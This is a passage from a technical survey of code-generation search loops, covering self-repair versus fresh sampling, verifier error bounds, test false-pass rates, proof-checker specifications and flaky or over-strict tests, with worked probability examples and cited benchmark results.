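The theorem bounds how much worse the generator does than its expert, but it doesn't bound the verifier's errors within one search. It doesn't include the number of candidates or the rule for choosing among them. It also assumes that the expert is good. If the verifier picks a wrong program as the training target, a generator could copy it perfectly and still fail the task.

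The property has proved useful for training. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) describes Cobalt, a method that cuts recorded attempts into partial ones and trains the model to complete each with a single program. According to the paper, Cobalt raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench by up to 9.0 percentage points for R1-Distill 8B and 6.2 for Qwen3 8B.

Recoverability also concerns what is possible rather than what a generator is likely to do. Earlier failures don't change which program would be best to write next, but they often affect which program a real generator writes.

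### Repair loops without a verifier

When N = 1, there is nothing to choose between, so the loop needs no verifier. The generator writes a program, the system runs it, and the generator tries to repair it until the tests pass or the loop reaches its turn limit. *Beyond Binary* (2026) uses this stopping rule. Researchers call the method self-repair or self-debugging, and some versions also ask the model to explain its code. Among the systems that *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) reviews, INTERVENOR allows three turns and PairCoder allows ten.

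Jain and colleagues' baselines include such a loop with the original Llama models. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one greedy attempt raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 52.1% to 58.9% on MBPP, but only from 59.8% to 60.4% on HumanEval. The smaller model gained 2.4 points on MBPP and 1.3 on HumanEval.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found larger gains with seven newer models and up to five attempts. Repair added 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the improvement. These gains are not directly comparable with µCode's, because Arimbur used the same tests to guide the repairs and to score the results.

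How often repair succeeds depends heavily on the type of error. On HumanEval, Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of name errors, such as an undefined variable, but only about 45% of *assertion failures*, in which the program runs but gives the wrong answer. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) ran a repair loop with four Qwen2.5 models. Assertion failures made up 79% of the tasks still unsolved after repair on BigCodeBench and 93% on LiveCodeBench.

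Their explanation is that a crash usually happens close to the fault, while a failed assertion only shows that something went wrong earlier. Suppose that the fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines. Finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, and a pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one. The program's output can provide more, and an *execution trace*, a record of the variables' values at each step, can provide more still:

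I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace),

where I(L; ·) is the information that the feedback contains about the faulty line L. The order follows because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict. A model may not be able to use all this information, however, and a long trace can distract it.

Feedback from tests tends to do best in experiments. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), it gave the highest overall repair rate of the feedback types compared, 66.6% after one repair, though a simple message was competitive.

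### Repair or fresh samples

Comparing a repair loop with a single attempt gives the loop credit for trying again as well as for the feedback. A fairer comparison uses the same budget for new programs that don't depend on the failed one. Suppose that a fresh program is correct with probability p and that a repair succeeds with probability q. Coverage for T fresh samples is 1 − (1 − p)^T, as before. For repair, the chance of at least one correct program in T attempts is

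1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^(T−1).

If a fresh program is correct with probability p = 0.3, three fresh samples include a correct one 66% of the time. Repair over three attempts succeeds 55% of the time if each repaired program is correct with probability q = 0.2, and 75% of the time if q = 0.4. On a given task, repair is better only when seeing the failure makes the next program more likely to be correct than a fresh one.

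Showing a small model its failed program can make its next program worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one program per task and had up to eight retries if that program failed. Some retries gave the model only the task. Others also included its failed program, with either just a notice that it was wrong or the full test output.

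The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of the tasks without retries, 68.8% with test feedback and 74.9% with fresh samples. Fresh samples also used half as many output tokens as feedback, so feedback appears helpful only in comparison with no retries. Including the test output made no measurable difference compared with giving the bare notice.

Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, the tendency of a model that sees its failed program to write it again with small changes. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Lengthening the prompt with solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length does not explain the loss. Asking the model to explain the failure before retrying reduced the copying and gave the best result of any method at 7 billion parameters, but it beat fresh samples by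 only 0.8 points and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

The penalty was smaller for better models. Showing the failed program with a bare notice lowered the score by 13.8 points for a DeepSeek-Coder model that solved 20% of tasks on its first try, and by 1.9 points for a Qwen model that solved 71%. Verma interprets this to mean that a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

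*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small models, finds more value in the test output. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the study concludes that feedback helps because a failing test is a counterexample to the program, not because the model sees the problem again. The two placebo-controlled studies disagree about whether the content of the feedback matters, but both use fresh samples as the baseline that repair has to beat.

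Larger models do better with repair. The table compares repair with drawing fresh samples, at roughly equal numbers of attempts. Adnan and Kuhn's figures cover only tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed to solve, and their repair method adds an execution trace.

| Tasks | Generator | Repair | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+; Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| MBPP+; Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.0% | 82.0% |
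| HumanEval; Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval; Arimbur | Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| HumanEval; Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| BigCodeBench, unsolved tasks; Adnan and Kuhn | Qwen2.5 7B | 29.1% | 26.3% |
| BigCodeBench, unsolved tasks; Adnan and Kuhn | Qwen2.5 72B | 27.1% | 15.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, unsolved tasks; Adnan and Kuhn | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 4.9% | 6.5% |

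Arimbur's comparison is confounded because the repairs used greedy decoding, while the fresh samples used a temperature of 0.8. The 2.4-point lead for Llama 3.3 70B also amounts to only four problems.

Arimbur concludes that repair always needs fewer tokens than fresh sampling, for example 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the total for fresh sampling appears to include all five samples for every problem. The model solved 83% of the problems on its first try. If fresh sampling matched that rate and also stopped at the first pass, it would need at most about 280 of the 820 samples, or roughly 80,000 tokens, which is fewer than repair used.

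Adnan and Kuhn's results are stronger evidence that repair can beat fresh sampling. Over all four model sizes, repair with traces solved 299 of the 1,014 unsolved BigCodeBench cases, compared with 227 for six fresh samples, and it solved more at every size. The gap widened as the models grew because fresh samples became less useful. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it gets new information. With traces, the share of repairs that resubmitted the old program fell from 28% to 8%.

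The 227 successes do not show that fresh samples beat ordinary repair, because Adnan and Kuhn chose these cases for ordinary repair's failure on them. Fresh samples might have failed on other tasks that repair had solved.

On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples did slightly better than repair with traces, though the difference of 29 successes to 22 could be chance. These are competition problems, where a failed program often needs a different algorithm, and a trace of the wrong algorithm doesn't supply one. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) had already described repeated sampling as a strong baseline for such problems. The repair loop also had no failing input to work on in 27.8% of the cases left unsolved after ordinary repair, because the program passed the public tests and failed only hidden ones. µCode's loop would have stopped there and returned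 the program.

The trend with model size suggests that anchoring should matter less for leading models from 2026, but none of these comparisons includes one.

µCode combines the two approaches. Its first turn consists of five fresh samples, and every program in later turns comes from a prompt that contains a failed one. Its training may reduce anchoring, because the generator practises writing a high-scoring program directly after a failure. With the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with each turn on both benchmarks, while the original Llama model and the one trained on successful attempts improved only marginally. But the single-turn runs in the main comparison wrote just one program per task, so they can't show whether three turns of five are better than 15 fresh programs chosen in the same way.

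## How far passing tests limits the verifier's errors

How often µCode's search returns a wrong program that passes the public tests depends on three probabilities for a single turn:

- q is the probability that the program the verifier chooses is correct.
- t is the probability that a correct chosen program passes the tests.
- f is the probability that a wrong chosen program passes them. This is the tests' *false-pass rate* for the programs this verifier picks.

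With probability qt, the chosen program is correct and passes. With probability (1 − q)f, it is wrong and passes. Otherwise it fails and the search goes on. The total probability of a pass is therefore

s = qt + (1 − q)f.

Suppose for now that the turns are independent and all have the same q, t and f. The search reaches turn k only if the previous k − 1 chosen programs failed, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Adding up the T turns gives

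P(returns a correct program that passes) = qt × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(T−1)] = (qt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^T).

Replacing qt with (1 − q)f gives the probability of returning a wrong program that passes. With probability (1 − s)^T, nothing passes.

The table is for three turns, with tests that pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.1). It compares a verifier that chooses correctly 50% of the time with one that chooses correctly 5% of the time.

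| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices without tests, one turn | 50% | 95% |
| Search returns a correct program that passes | 82.6% | 12.9% |
| Search returns a wrong program that passes | 8.3% | 24.6% |
| Nothing passes | 9.1% | 62.5% |
| Wrong share among passing programs | 9% | 66% |

The tests are equally good in both columns, but about two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong when q = 0.05. So a 10% false-pass rate doesn't mean that 10% of passing programs are wrong. Extra turns don't change the share of passing programs that are wrong, because the factor 1 − (1 − s)^T is the same for correct and wrong programs and cancels out.

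### What tests do to the odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a chosen program is wrong after it passes the tests are f/t times the odds before, and f/t is 1/10 in the example. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:10 for the better verifier and from 19:1 to 1.9:1 for the worse one.

A bad verifier can therefore still do a lot of harm. Suppose that half of the generator's programs are correct, but the verifier favours wrong ones so strongly that q is only 0.05. Among chosen programs that pass the tests, 9% would be wrong with random choice and 66% with this verifier. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false-pass rate of about 1 in 100 with random choice and about 1 in 1,900 with the verifier.

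A check with a low false-pass rate helps only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Bae (2026, *Give Up to Get More*) used learned verifiers as pass-or-fail checks by accepting every answer that scored above a threshold. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, on problems that it solved less than 30% of the time. On MATH-500, the best of these verifiers accepted 1% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones, so the odds of being correct were 15 times as high for an accepted answer as for a random one. On GPQA, with a looser threshold, the same verifier accepted 5% of the wrong answers but only 3% of the correct ones, so an accepted answer was less likely to be correct than a random one.

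### A bound for any verifier

The formula uses q and f, which both depend on the verifier, but a cruder bound holds for every verifier. Suppose that, whatever has happened earlier in the search, each sampled program has a probability of at most e of being wrong but able to pass the tests. The search samples at most NT programs, with N per turn, so adding the individual probabilities shows that the probability of sampling at least one such program is at most NTe. The search only returns programs it has sampled, so the probability of returning a wrong program that passes is also at most NTe, however the verifier ranks the samples.

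If half of the sampled programs are wrong and 1% of wrong programs pass the tests, then e = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With µCode's five candidates and three turns, the bound is 15 × 0.005 = 7.5%. If 10% of wrong programs pass, e is 0.05 and the bound is 75%, which is nearly useless.

Because e applies whatever happened earlier, each new program has a probability of at least 1 − e of being correct or failing the tests. This gives a slightly better bound on the risk, 1 − (1 − e)^(NT), which is 7.2% for e = 0.005 and 54% for e = 0.05.

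An adversarial verifier could come close to this limit by choosing a wrong program that passes whenever the pool contains one, and otherwise a program that fails, so that the search continues. Choosing one sample at random each turn is much safer, with a risk of at most Te, or 1.5% for e = 0.005. The worst possible ranking can thus raise the bound by a factor of N, the number of candidates per turn.

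The bound does not cover correct programs that the search misses. If a verifier always gave the top score to a program that crashes, it would never return a wrong program that passes the tests, but it would never return a correct one either. Running the tests on all N candidates before choosing, as µCode's test-based selectors do, prevents this.

Even when the bound is small, a large share of the programs that pass can also be wrong. Suppose that only one sample in 1,000 is correct on a hard task, and that e = 0.005 is the actual rate at which wrong programs pass. The search returns a wrong, passing program at most 7.5% of the time, but passing programs are five times as likely to be wrong as right.

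Showing that e is small takes a lot of data. Keeping the risk below 1% with 15 samples requires an e of about 0.00067. To show this with 95% confidence, someone would have to sample about 4,500 programs, from later turns as well as the first, and find none that is wrong and passes. They would also need a better set of tests to recognise the wrong programs.

### The ceiling on resampling

Iyengar proves the same success formula for a single pool of N candidates. Each candidate is correct with probability p. The check, which may be a set of tests or a model, accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. With a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p), a system that returns a random accepted candidate succeeds with probability

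(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The proof assigns every candidate a random arrival time, so choosing at random among the accepted candidates is the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive. This is the search loop with one candidate per turn, so p, τ and N replace q, t and T.

As N grows, the success probability rises towards a *precision ceiling* of a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. With p = 0.5, τ = 1 and f = 0.1, the success probability is 82.6% for three candidates, as before, and never exceeds 91% however many are sampled.

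Iyengar also bounds the loss from wrong acceptances. A check that accepted the same correct candidates but no wrong ones would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − τp)^N. Averaged over tasks, the real check falls short of this by at most

N × E[f(1 − p)].

The two checks can lead to different choices only if the real check accepts a wrong candidate, which happens with probability f(1 − p) for each sample. This probability has the same role as e, so this is the bound for any verifier with a single turn.

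With p = 0.5, τ = 1, f = 0.01 and 15 candidates, the bound is again 7.5 percentage points, but the formula gives a loss of one point. Among accepted candidates, correct ones outnumber wrong ones 100 to 1, so random choice rarely picks a wrong one. The worst ranking would pick a wrong one whenever one was accepted, which happens 7.2% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already used the ceiling to argue that weak models can't always match stronger ones by sampling more programs. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests pass 10% of its wrong programs, its ceiling is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08) = 71%. Resampling therefore can't raise its accuracy to that of a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first try.

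The argument assumes that the system treats all passing programs alike. A learned verifier that ranks the passing programs can exceed the 71% ceiling if it puts correct programs above wrong ones, but it can do worse than random choice if its top scores are unreliable.

### When later turns are harder

As with coverage, using averages over many tasks makes the formula too optimistic. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so the tasks that reach later turns are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. A sample is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. They took these values from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+, and they imply the following:

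| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Task is hard | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes | Wrong share among passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 58% |

A program that passes on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the tests are the same. Over three attempts, the model returns a correct program 67% of the time, a wrong one 21% of the time, and no program 12% of the time. With the average success rate of 55.9%, the single-task formula predicts 81%, 16% and 4%.

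When the generator can't solve a task, every pass is a false pass. If we assume a false-pass rate of 5%, 16 attempts at such a task end in a wrong acceptance 1 − 0.95^16 = 56% of the time. In Bae's data, Llama-3-8B never solved 91% of 140 CodeContests problems, so 16 attempts at each problem would produce wrong acceptances on about half of the whole set. Even with a perfect check, an average of 16 attempts per problem solved only 5.5%. A check that seems strict can therefore accept far more wrong programs than right ones.

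### When feedback links the turns

Because µCode's generator sees its failed programs, later turns aren't independent repeats of the first. The calculation can allow for this. Let q_k, t_k and f_k be the probabilities for turn k, given that the search has reached it, and let s_k be the corresponding probability of a pass. Then

P(returns a correct program that passes) = Σ q_k t_k × (1 − s_1) × … × (1 − s_(k−1)), summed over k = 1 to T.

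This doesn't assume independence, but it requires separate measurements for each turn. The bound NTe still holds, as long as e covers programs written after feedback.

The success rate tends to fall with each iteration. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software packages and checks each repair by rebuilding the package. With GPT-5-mini, it repaired 63 of 219 packages within one iteration, 95 within two and 118 within three. If every iteration had repaired 28.8% of the remaining packages, as the first did, the total after three would have been about 140. These totals can't show whether the feedback became less useful or the remaining packages were harder.

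Individual cases vary a lot. In Arimbur's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B solved one HumanEval problem after failing three times with assertion errors, but made assertion errors on all five attempts at another. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes an analysis in which debugging had lost all its effectiveness by the third attempt for GPT-4 and by the fourth for GPT-3.5.

Anchoring affects the two kinds of error differently. Unless test results vary from run to run, an exact copy of a failed program will fail the same tests again, so it wastes a turn but can't add a wrong program that passes. A small edit that fixes only the failing test case is more dangerous because it can raise f in later turns.

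### When the verifier and the tests miss the same faults

The value of f has to be measured on wrong programs that the verifier would choose, because randomly sampled ones can make the tests look much better than they are. Suppose 80% of wrong programs have crude faults that the tests always catch, and 20% have subtle faults that the tests catch half the time. A random wrong program then passes 10% of the time.

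A learned verifier probably recognises many crude faults too. If 80% of the wrong programs it chooses have subtle faults, like the one in the pile-splitting program `int(n/2)`, f is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With q = 0.5 and three turns, the search then has a 28% chance of returning a wrong program that passes the tests, rather than 8.3%.

There is stronger evidence that programs share faults with each other than that verifiers share faults with tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) studied programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting on the output among three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the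 programs came from one model.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work on combining the outputs of several separately written programs, and reports that programmers who share training or reference materials tend to misread a task in the same way. A verifier and a test-writing model built from similar language models might do the same, though neither study tests this directly.

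Language-model judges share errors. Iyengar tested eight on MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls raised the acceptance rate of correct answers, t, from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised that of wrong answers, f, from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra checks reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong only when f/t falls. Here it rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56, so the extra calls made accepted answers no more trustworthy. On GPQA, nine calls made accepted answers more trustworthy by lowering f by a quarter and raising t by 7%.

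### When nothing passes

The formulas count only programs that pass, but µCode's loop returns its last choice at the turn limit even if it failed. With q = 0.5, t = 1 and f = 0.1, nothing passes in 9.1% of searches, and another 8.3% return a wrong program that passes, so 17.4% of searches return a wrong program. With q = 0.05, 87% do.

If t is below 1, the tests reject some correct programs, so a few of the programs returned at the limit are correct. With t = 0.9, q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, no program passes in 12.5% of searches, and a tenth of those searches return a correct program.

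### Proof checkers

A proof checker can reduce f to zero, in a limited sense. The generator writes a program and, where necessary, a proof that it satisfies a *specification*, a precise statement of which inputs are allowed and what the output must be. The checker accepts only if the proof covers every allowed input. With f = 0, the wrong share is zero and the success formula becomes

1 − (1 − qt)^T.

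Suppose q is 0.05 and the checker accepts half of the correct programs, because the others come without a proof it can check. If turns are independent, the search succeeds 7% of the time with 3 turns and 92% of the time with 100. With the tests in the earlier example, the success rate could never exceed 34%, however many turns the search had. With a proof checker, a bad learned verifier can still waste turns, but it can't cause the search to accept a program that violates the specification.

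The specification may not say what the user wants, however. For the pile-splitting task, a good one requires a whole number r with

2r ≤ n < 2r + 2.

Only one r satisfies this for each n. `int(n/2)` violates it for some huge piles, so a checker that models Python's arithmetic correctly would reject that program. If the specification required only 0 ≤ 2r ≤ n, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy it.

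Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, found many specifications of this kind in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. When the researchers replaced the program with one that always returns 0, Dafny accepted the replacement. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

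Silva and colleagues call a specification *weak* if it allows more than one output for some input. Of the 3,910 specifications they examined, 3,323 (85%) were weak. Some of these may still be correct, because some tasks have several acceptable answers. A specification that allows only one output for each input can also be wrong, if that output isn't the intended one.

Verified systems outside benchmarks have had this problem too. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that prevents repeated requests, and the program still passed verification.

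A specification may also be a poor translation from another language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that, in a manual inspection of successfully verified programs, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So f, measured against what the user intended, can be well above zero even when the checker makes no mistakes.

An extra check can catch some of these cases. *VerMCTS*, by Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, describes a search in which a language model writes programs and proofs. The search succeeds only when the checker accepts a complete program. The model also writes the statement it proves, so it could prove something other than what the task asked for. The researchers therefore add a second statement, hidden from the model, that follows from the first only if the model proved the right property.

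The proof may also rest on a false assumption, which can be used to prove anything. An audit in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) found that a supporting proof file for the Lean checker could introduce such an assumption. The system therefore had to control what the proof files could assume, as well as require the checker to report success.

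## Wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

The formulas for the search loop assume known values for f, the rate at which wrong programs pass the tests, and t, the rate at which correct programs pass them. Measuring f requires a second, more thorough set of tests to identify the wrong programs that passed the first. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend HumanEval and MBPP, provide such tests.

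### Measuring wrong passes

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to filter programs and the extended tests to judge whether they were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from early code generators such as CodeGen to GPT-4o. They counted a program as a wrong pass if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

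One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that picks out the right numbers but applies `int()` to each, so it returns 2.5 as 2. The program passed because the original tests use only whole numbers. Another task is to sort number words. Code Llama 7B's program goes through the words from "zero" to "nine" and keeps each one that occurs in the input, so "two one two" becomes "one two".

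Some of the verdicts are debatable. One MBPP task is to return all words in a text with at least four characters. GPT-3.5's program splits the text at spaces, so it returns "long." for the last word of a sentence, while the correct output under the extended test is "long" without the full stop. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks don't specify how to treat unusual inputs. They also dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones, which suggested that the extended tests were probably wrong.

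Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, the share was so large that even unlimited resampling could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

Most of the wrong programs that passed came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks in the analysis, more than 10% of passing programs were wrong. A single false-pass rate for a whole benchmark therefore doesn't show the large differences between tasks.

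### How many attempts are worth making

The share of wrong programs rises with the number of attempts because easy tasks finish early, leaving harder tasks for later attempts. On any one task, the tenth program drawn is no more likely to be wrong than the first.

In the two-type model of easy and hard tasks, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 16% of returned programs are wrong after one attempt, and this share approaches 28% as the number of attempts grows.

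Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passed a value of −c, and no answer a value of 0. They used 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average value for each limit on the number of attempts. With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When c was high enough, making no attempts was best. These results do not account for computing time.

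A simple rule explains them. An extra attempt adds value only if

P(correct and passes) > c × P(wrong and passes),

so the wrong share among programs passing on that attempt must be below 1/(1 + c). For c = 4 the limit is 20%. In the two-type model the share is 16% on the first attempt and 42% on the second, so one attempt is best. For c = 10 the limit is 9%, and even the first attempt does more harm than good.

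The best number of attempts was not always small. The wrong share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, for which many more attempts were worthwhile when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also did not estimate c for any real use, and it could differ enormously between a throwaway script and code that protects passwords.

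A learned verifier could apply the same rule to individual programs. If its score is a well-calibrated probability that a passing program is correct, the system should return the program only when the score exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4.

### Stronger generators and the false-pass rate

Iyengar used the same released programs and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+. The public tests in CodeContests gave the same ordering.

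Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two papers measure different things under the name "false positives". Iyengar's figure is the false-pass rate, a fraction of the wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues plot how many of the passing programs are correct, which also depends on how many correct programs the generator writes. Here are two invented generators, with tests that pass every correct program:

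| Per 1,000 programs | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong | 950 | 100 |
| False-pass rate | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong and passing | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong share among passing programs | 27.5% | 3.2% |

The strong generator's wrong programs are 15 times as likely to pass as the weak generator's, yet its passing programs are far more trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing program is wrong are f × (1 − p)/p here, where f is the probability that a wrong program passes and p is the generator's accuracy. Between the weak generator and the strong one, f rises 15-fold while (1 − p)/p falls 171-fold, so the odds fall about 11-fold.

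A better generator could also increase the share of passing programs that are wrong. If accuracy rose from 20% to 40% while the false-pass rate rose from 2% to 10%, that share would rise from 7% to 13%. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the gain in accuracy outweighed the rise in the false-pass rate.

The rise in f probably occurs because the errors that remain as generators improve are harder for tests to catch. A weak model writes many programs that crash or solve the wrong problem, and almost any test exposes those. A strong model's errors are more often confined to unusual inputs. A team that evaluates its tests on one generator's programs therefore has to evaluate them again when it changes the generator.

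Learned verifiers used as pass-or-fail checks show the same effect, but it is easier to correct. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about as many as expected by chance. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust, so correcting the effect there requires more tests or better ones.

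### What a larger test set adds

If a wrong program passes a randomly chosen test with probability u, and the tests are drawn independently, it passes all k tests with probability u^k. Because u differs from program to program, the false-pass rate for k tests is the average of u^k over the wrong programs.

Suppose 90% of wrong programs fail every test and the other 10% pass each test independently with probability 0.9. Then 9% of wrong programs pass one test, and 0.1 × 0.9^10 = 3.5% pass ten. If every wrong program instead had a 0.09 probability of passing each test, ten tests would reject practically all of them. The rate falls more slowly in the first case because the first test removes all the programs that fail every test, leaving only those that are hardest to catch.

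Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), who first published their study of staged verification as *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, report how much of the 7-billion-parameter generator's output each filter removes. The percentages count tokens rather than programs:

| Tests in the filter | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 8.4% | 22.9% |
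| 3 | 92.9% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 18.8% | 37.9% |

On CodeContests, the first test removes nearly all the wrong programs that testing removes, but on HumanEval it removes less than half as many as ten tests do. Stopping after one test on HumanEval would therefore leave many wrong programs in the pool.

Orlanski and colleagues also report a "false-positive rate" for randomly chosen CodeContests tests. For a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, it is 86.3% with one test and 60.1% with ten. This rate seems to be the share of passing programs that are wrong. It can't be the share of wrong programs that pass, because this generator's programs pass only 6% of the tests on average, so only about 6% of all its programs would pass one random test.

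On that reading, the tests are strict, but most passing programs are still wrong because so few of the sampled programs were correct. About 6.3 wrong programs pass for every correct one when there is one test, compared with 1.5 when there are ten. The nine extra tests therefore remove roughly three quarters of the wrong programs that passed the first. For a 3-billion-parameter generator, the share of passing programs that are wrong falls from 79.6% to 51.2%.

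Orlanski and colleagues' choice of tests made little difference. Within a problem, the rate typically varied by 3 to 5 percentage points between random selections. They conclude that wrong programs from language models tend to fail on many inputs rather than only on special cases. But they measured this only for the two small generators, because programs from the larger ones kept hanging the test machine. Iyengar's results suggest that the choice of tests matters more for strong generators.

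Catching a fault that affects few inputs can take very many tests. A program that fails on a fraction d of inputs passes k random tests with probability (1 − d)^k, so catching the fault 95% of the time takes about 3/d tests, or about 300 if it affects 1% of inputs.

### What unreliable and over-strict tests do to the loop

Tests can also fail correct programs. Brown and colleagues came across two forms of this while measuring coverage.

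A *flaky* test can give different results when run twice on the same program. One study found flaky tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, and some of these tests occasionally failed even the benchmark's own reference fix. In two problems, the code handles Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference fixes sort the items, but some model-written fixes don't, so they pass on some runs and fail on others.

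Tests can also be *over-strict*, meaning they reject correct programs. Some CodeContests problems allow several correct outputs for one input, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs made by automatically changing existing ones, and some of these inputs break the problem's rules, for example by using zero where the description promises a positive number. Brown and colleagues ran each problem's tests on the correct solutions that come with the dataset. Of the 122 problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed.

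When tests are flaky, a program that failed can pass if it is submitted again. Suppose a wrong program passes on 20% of runs. If an anchored generator writes it three times, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once, which ends the loop. Requiring three passes in a row would cut the chance of accepting a single submission of this program from 20% to 0.8%, but a correct program that passes on 90% of runs would then be accepted only 73% of the time.

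Over-strict tests lower t. The next table uses the earlier example of a three-turn search with q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, where q is the chance that the chosen program is correct:

| Correct programs that pass (t) | Search returns a correct passing program | Search returns a wrong passing program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| 0% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

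Wrong passes increase even though f stays the same, because each time the search rejects a correct program, it continues and may accept a wrong one. In the last row, only wrong programs can pass.

µCode's feedback may make this worse than the table suggests, since the table treats turns as independent. After a correct program fails, the loop adds it to the prompt as a failed attempt. The generator may then break something that worked, or adopt whatever peculiarity the tests demand.

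When no program passes the tests, the last one chosen is still correct in 36% of cases with t = 50% and in 53% with t = 0. These correct programs would fail a benchmark with the same over-strict tests, but a person could use them. If the tests are known to be over-strict, it makes sense to show the user the last program chosen, with a warning, instead of discarding it.

Rejecting correct programs does the most harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar gives an example that uses a learned verifier instead of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, accepting a single patch only if the verifier scored it at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there were no others to use instead.

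### Audits of software benchmarks

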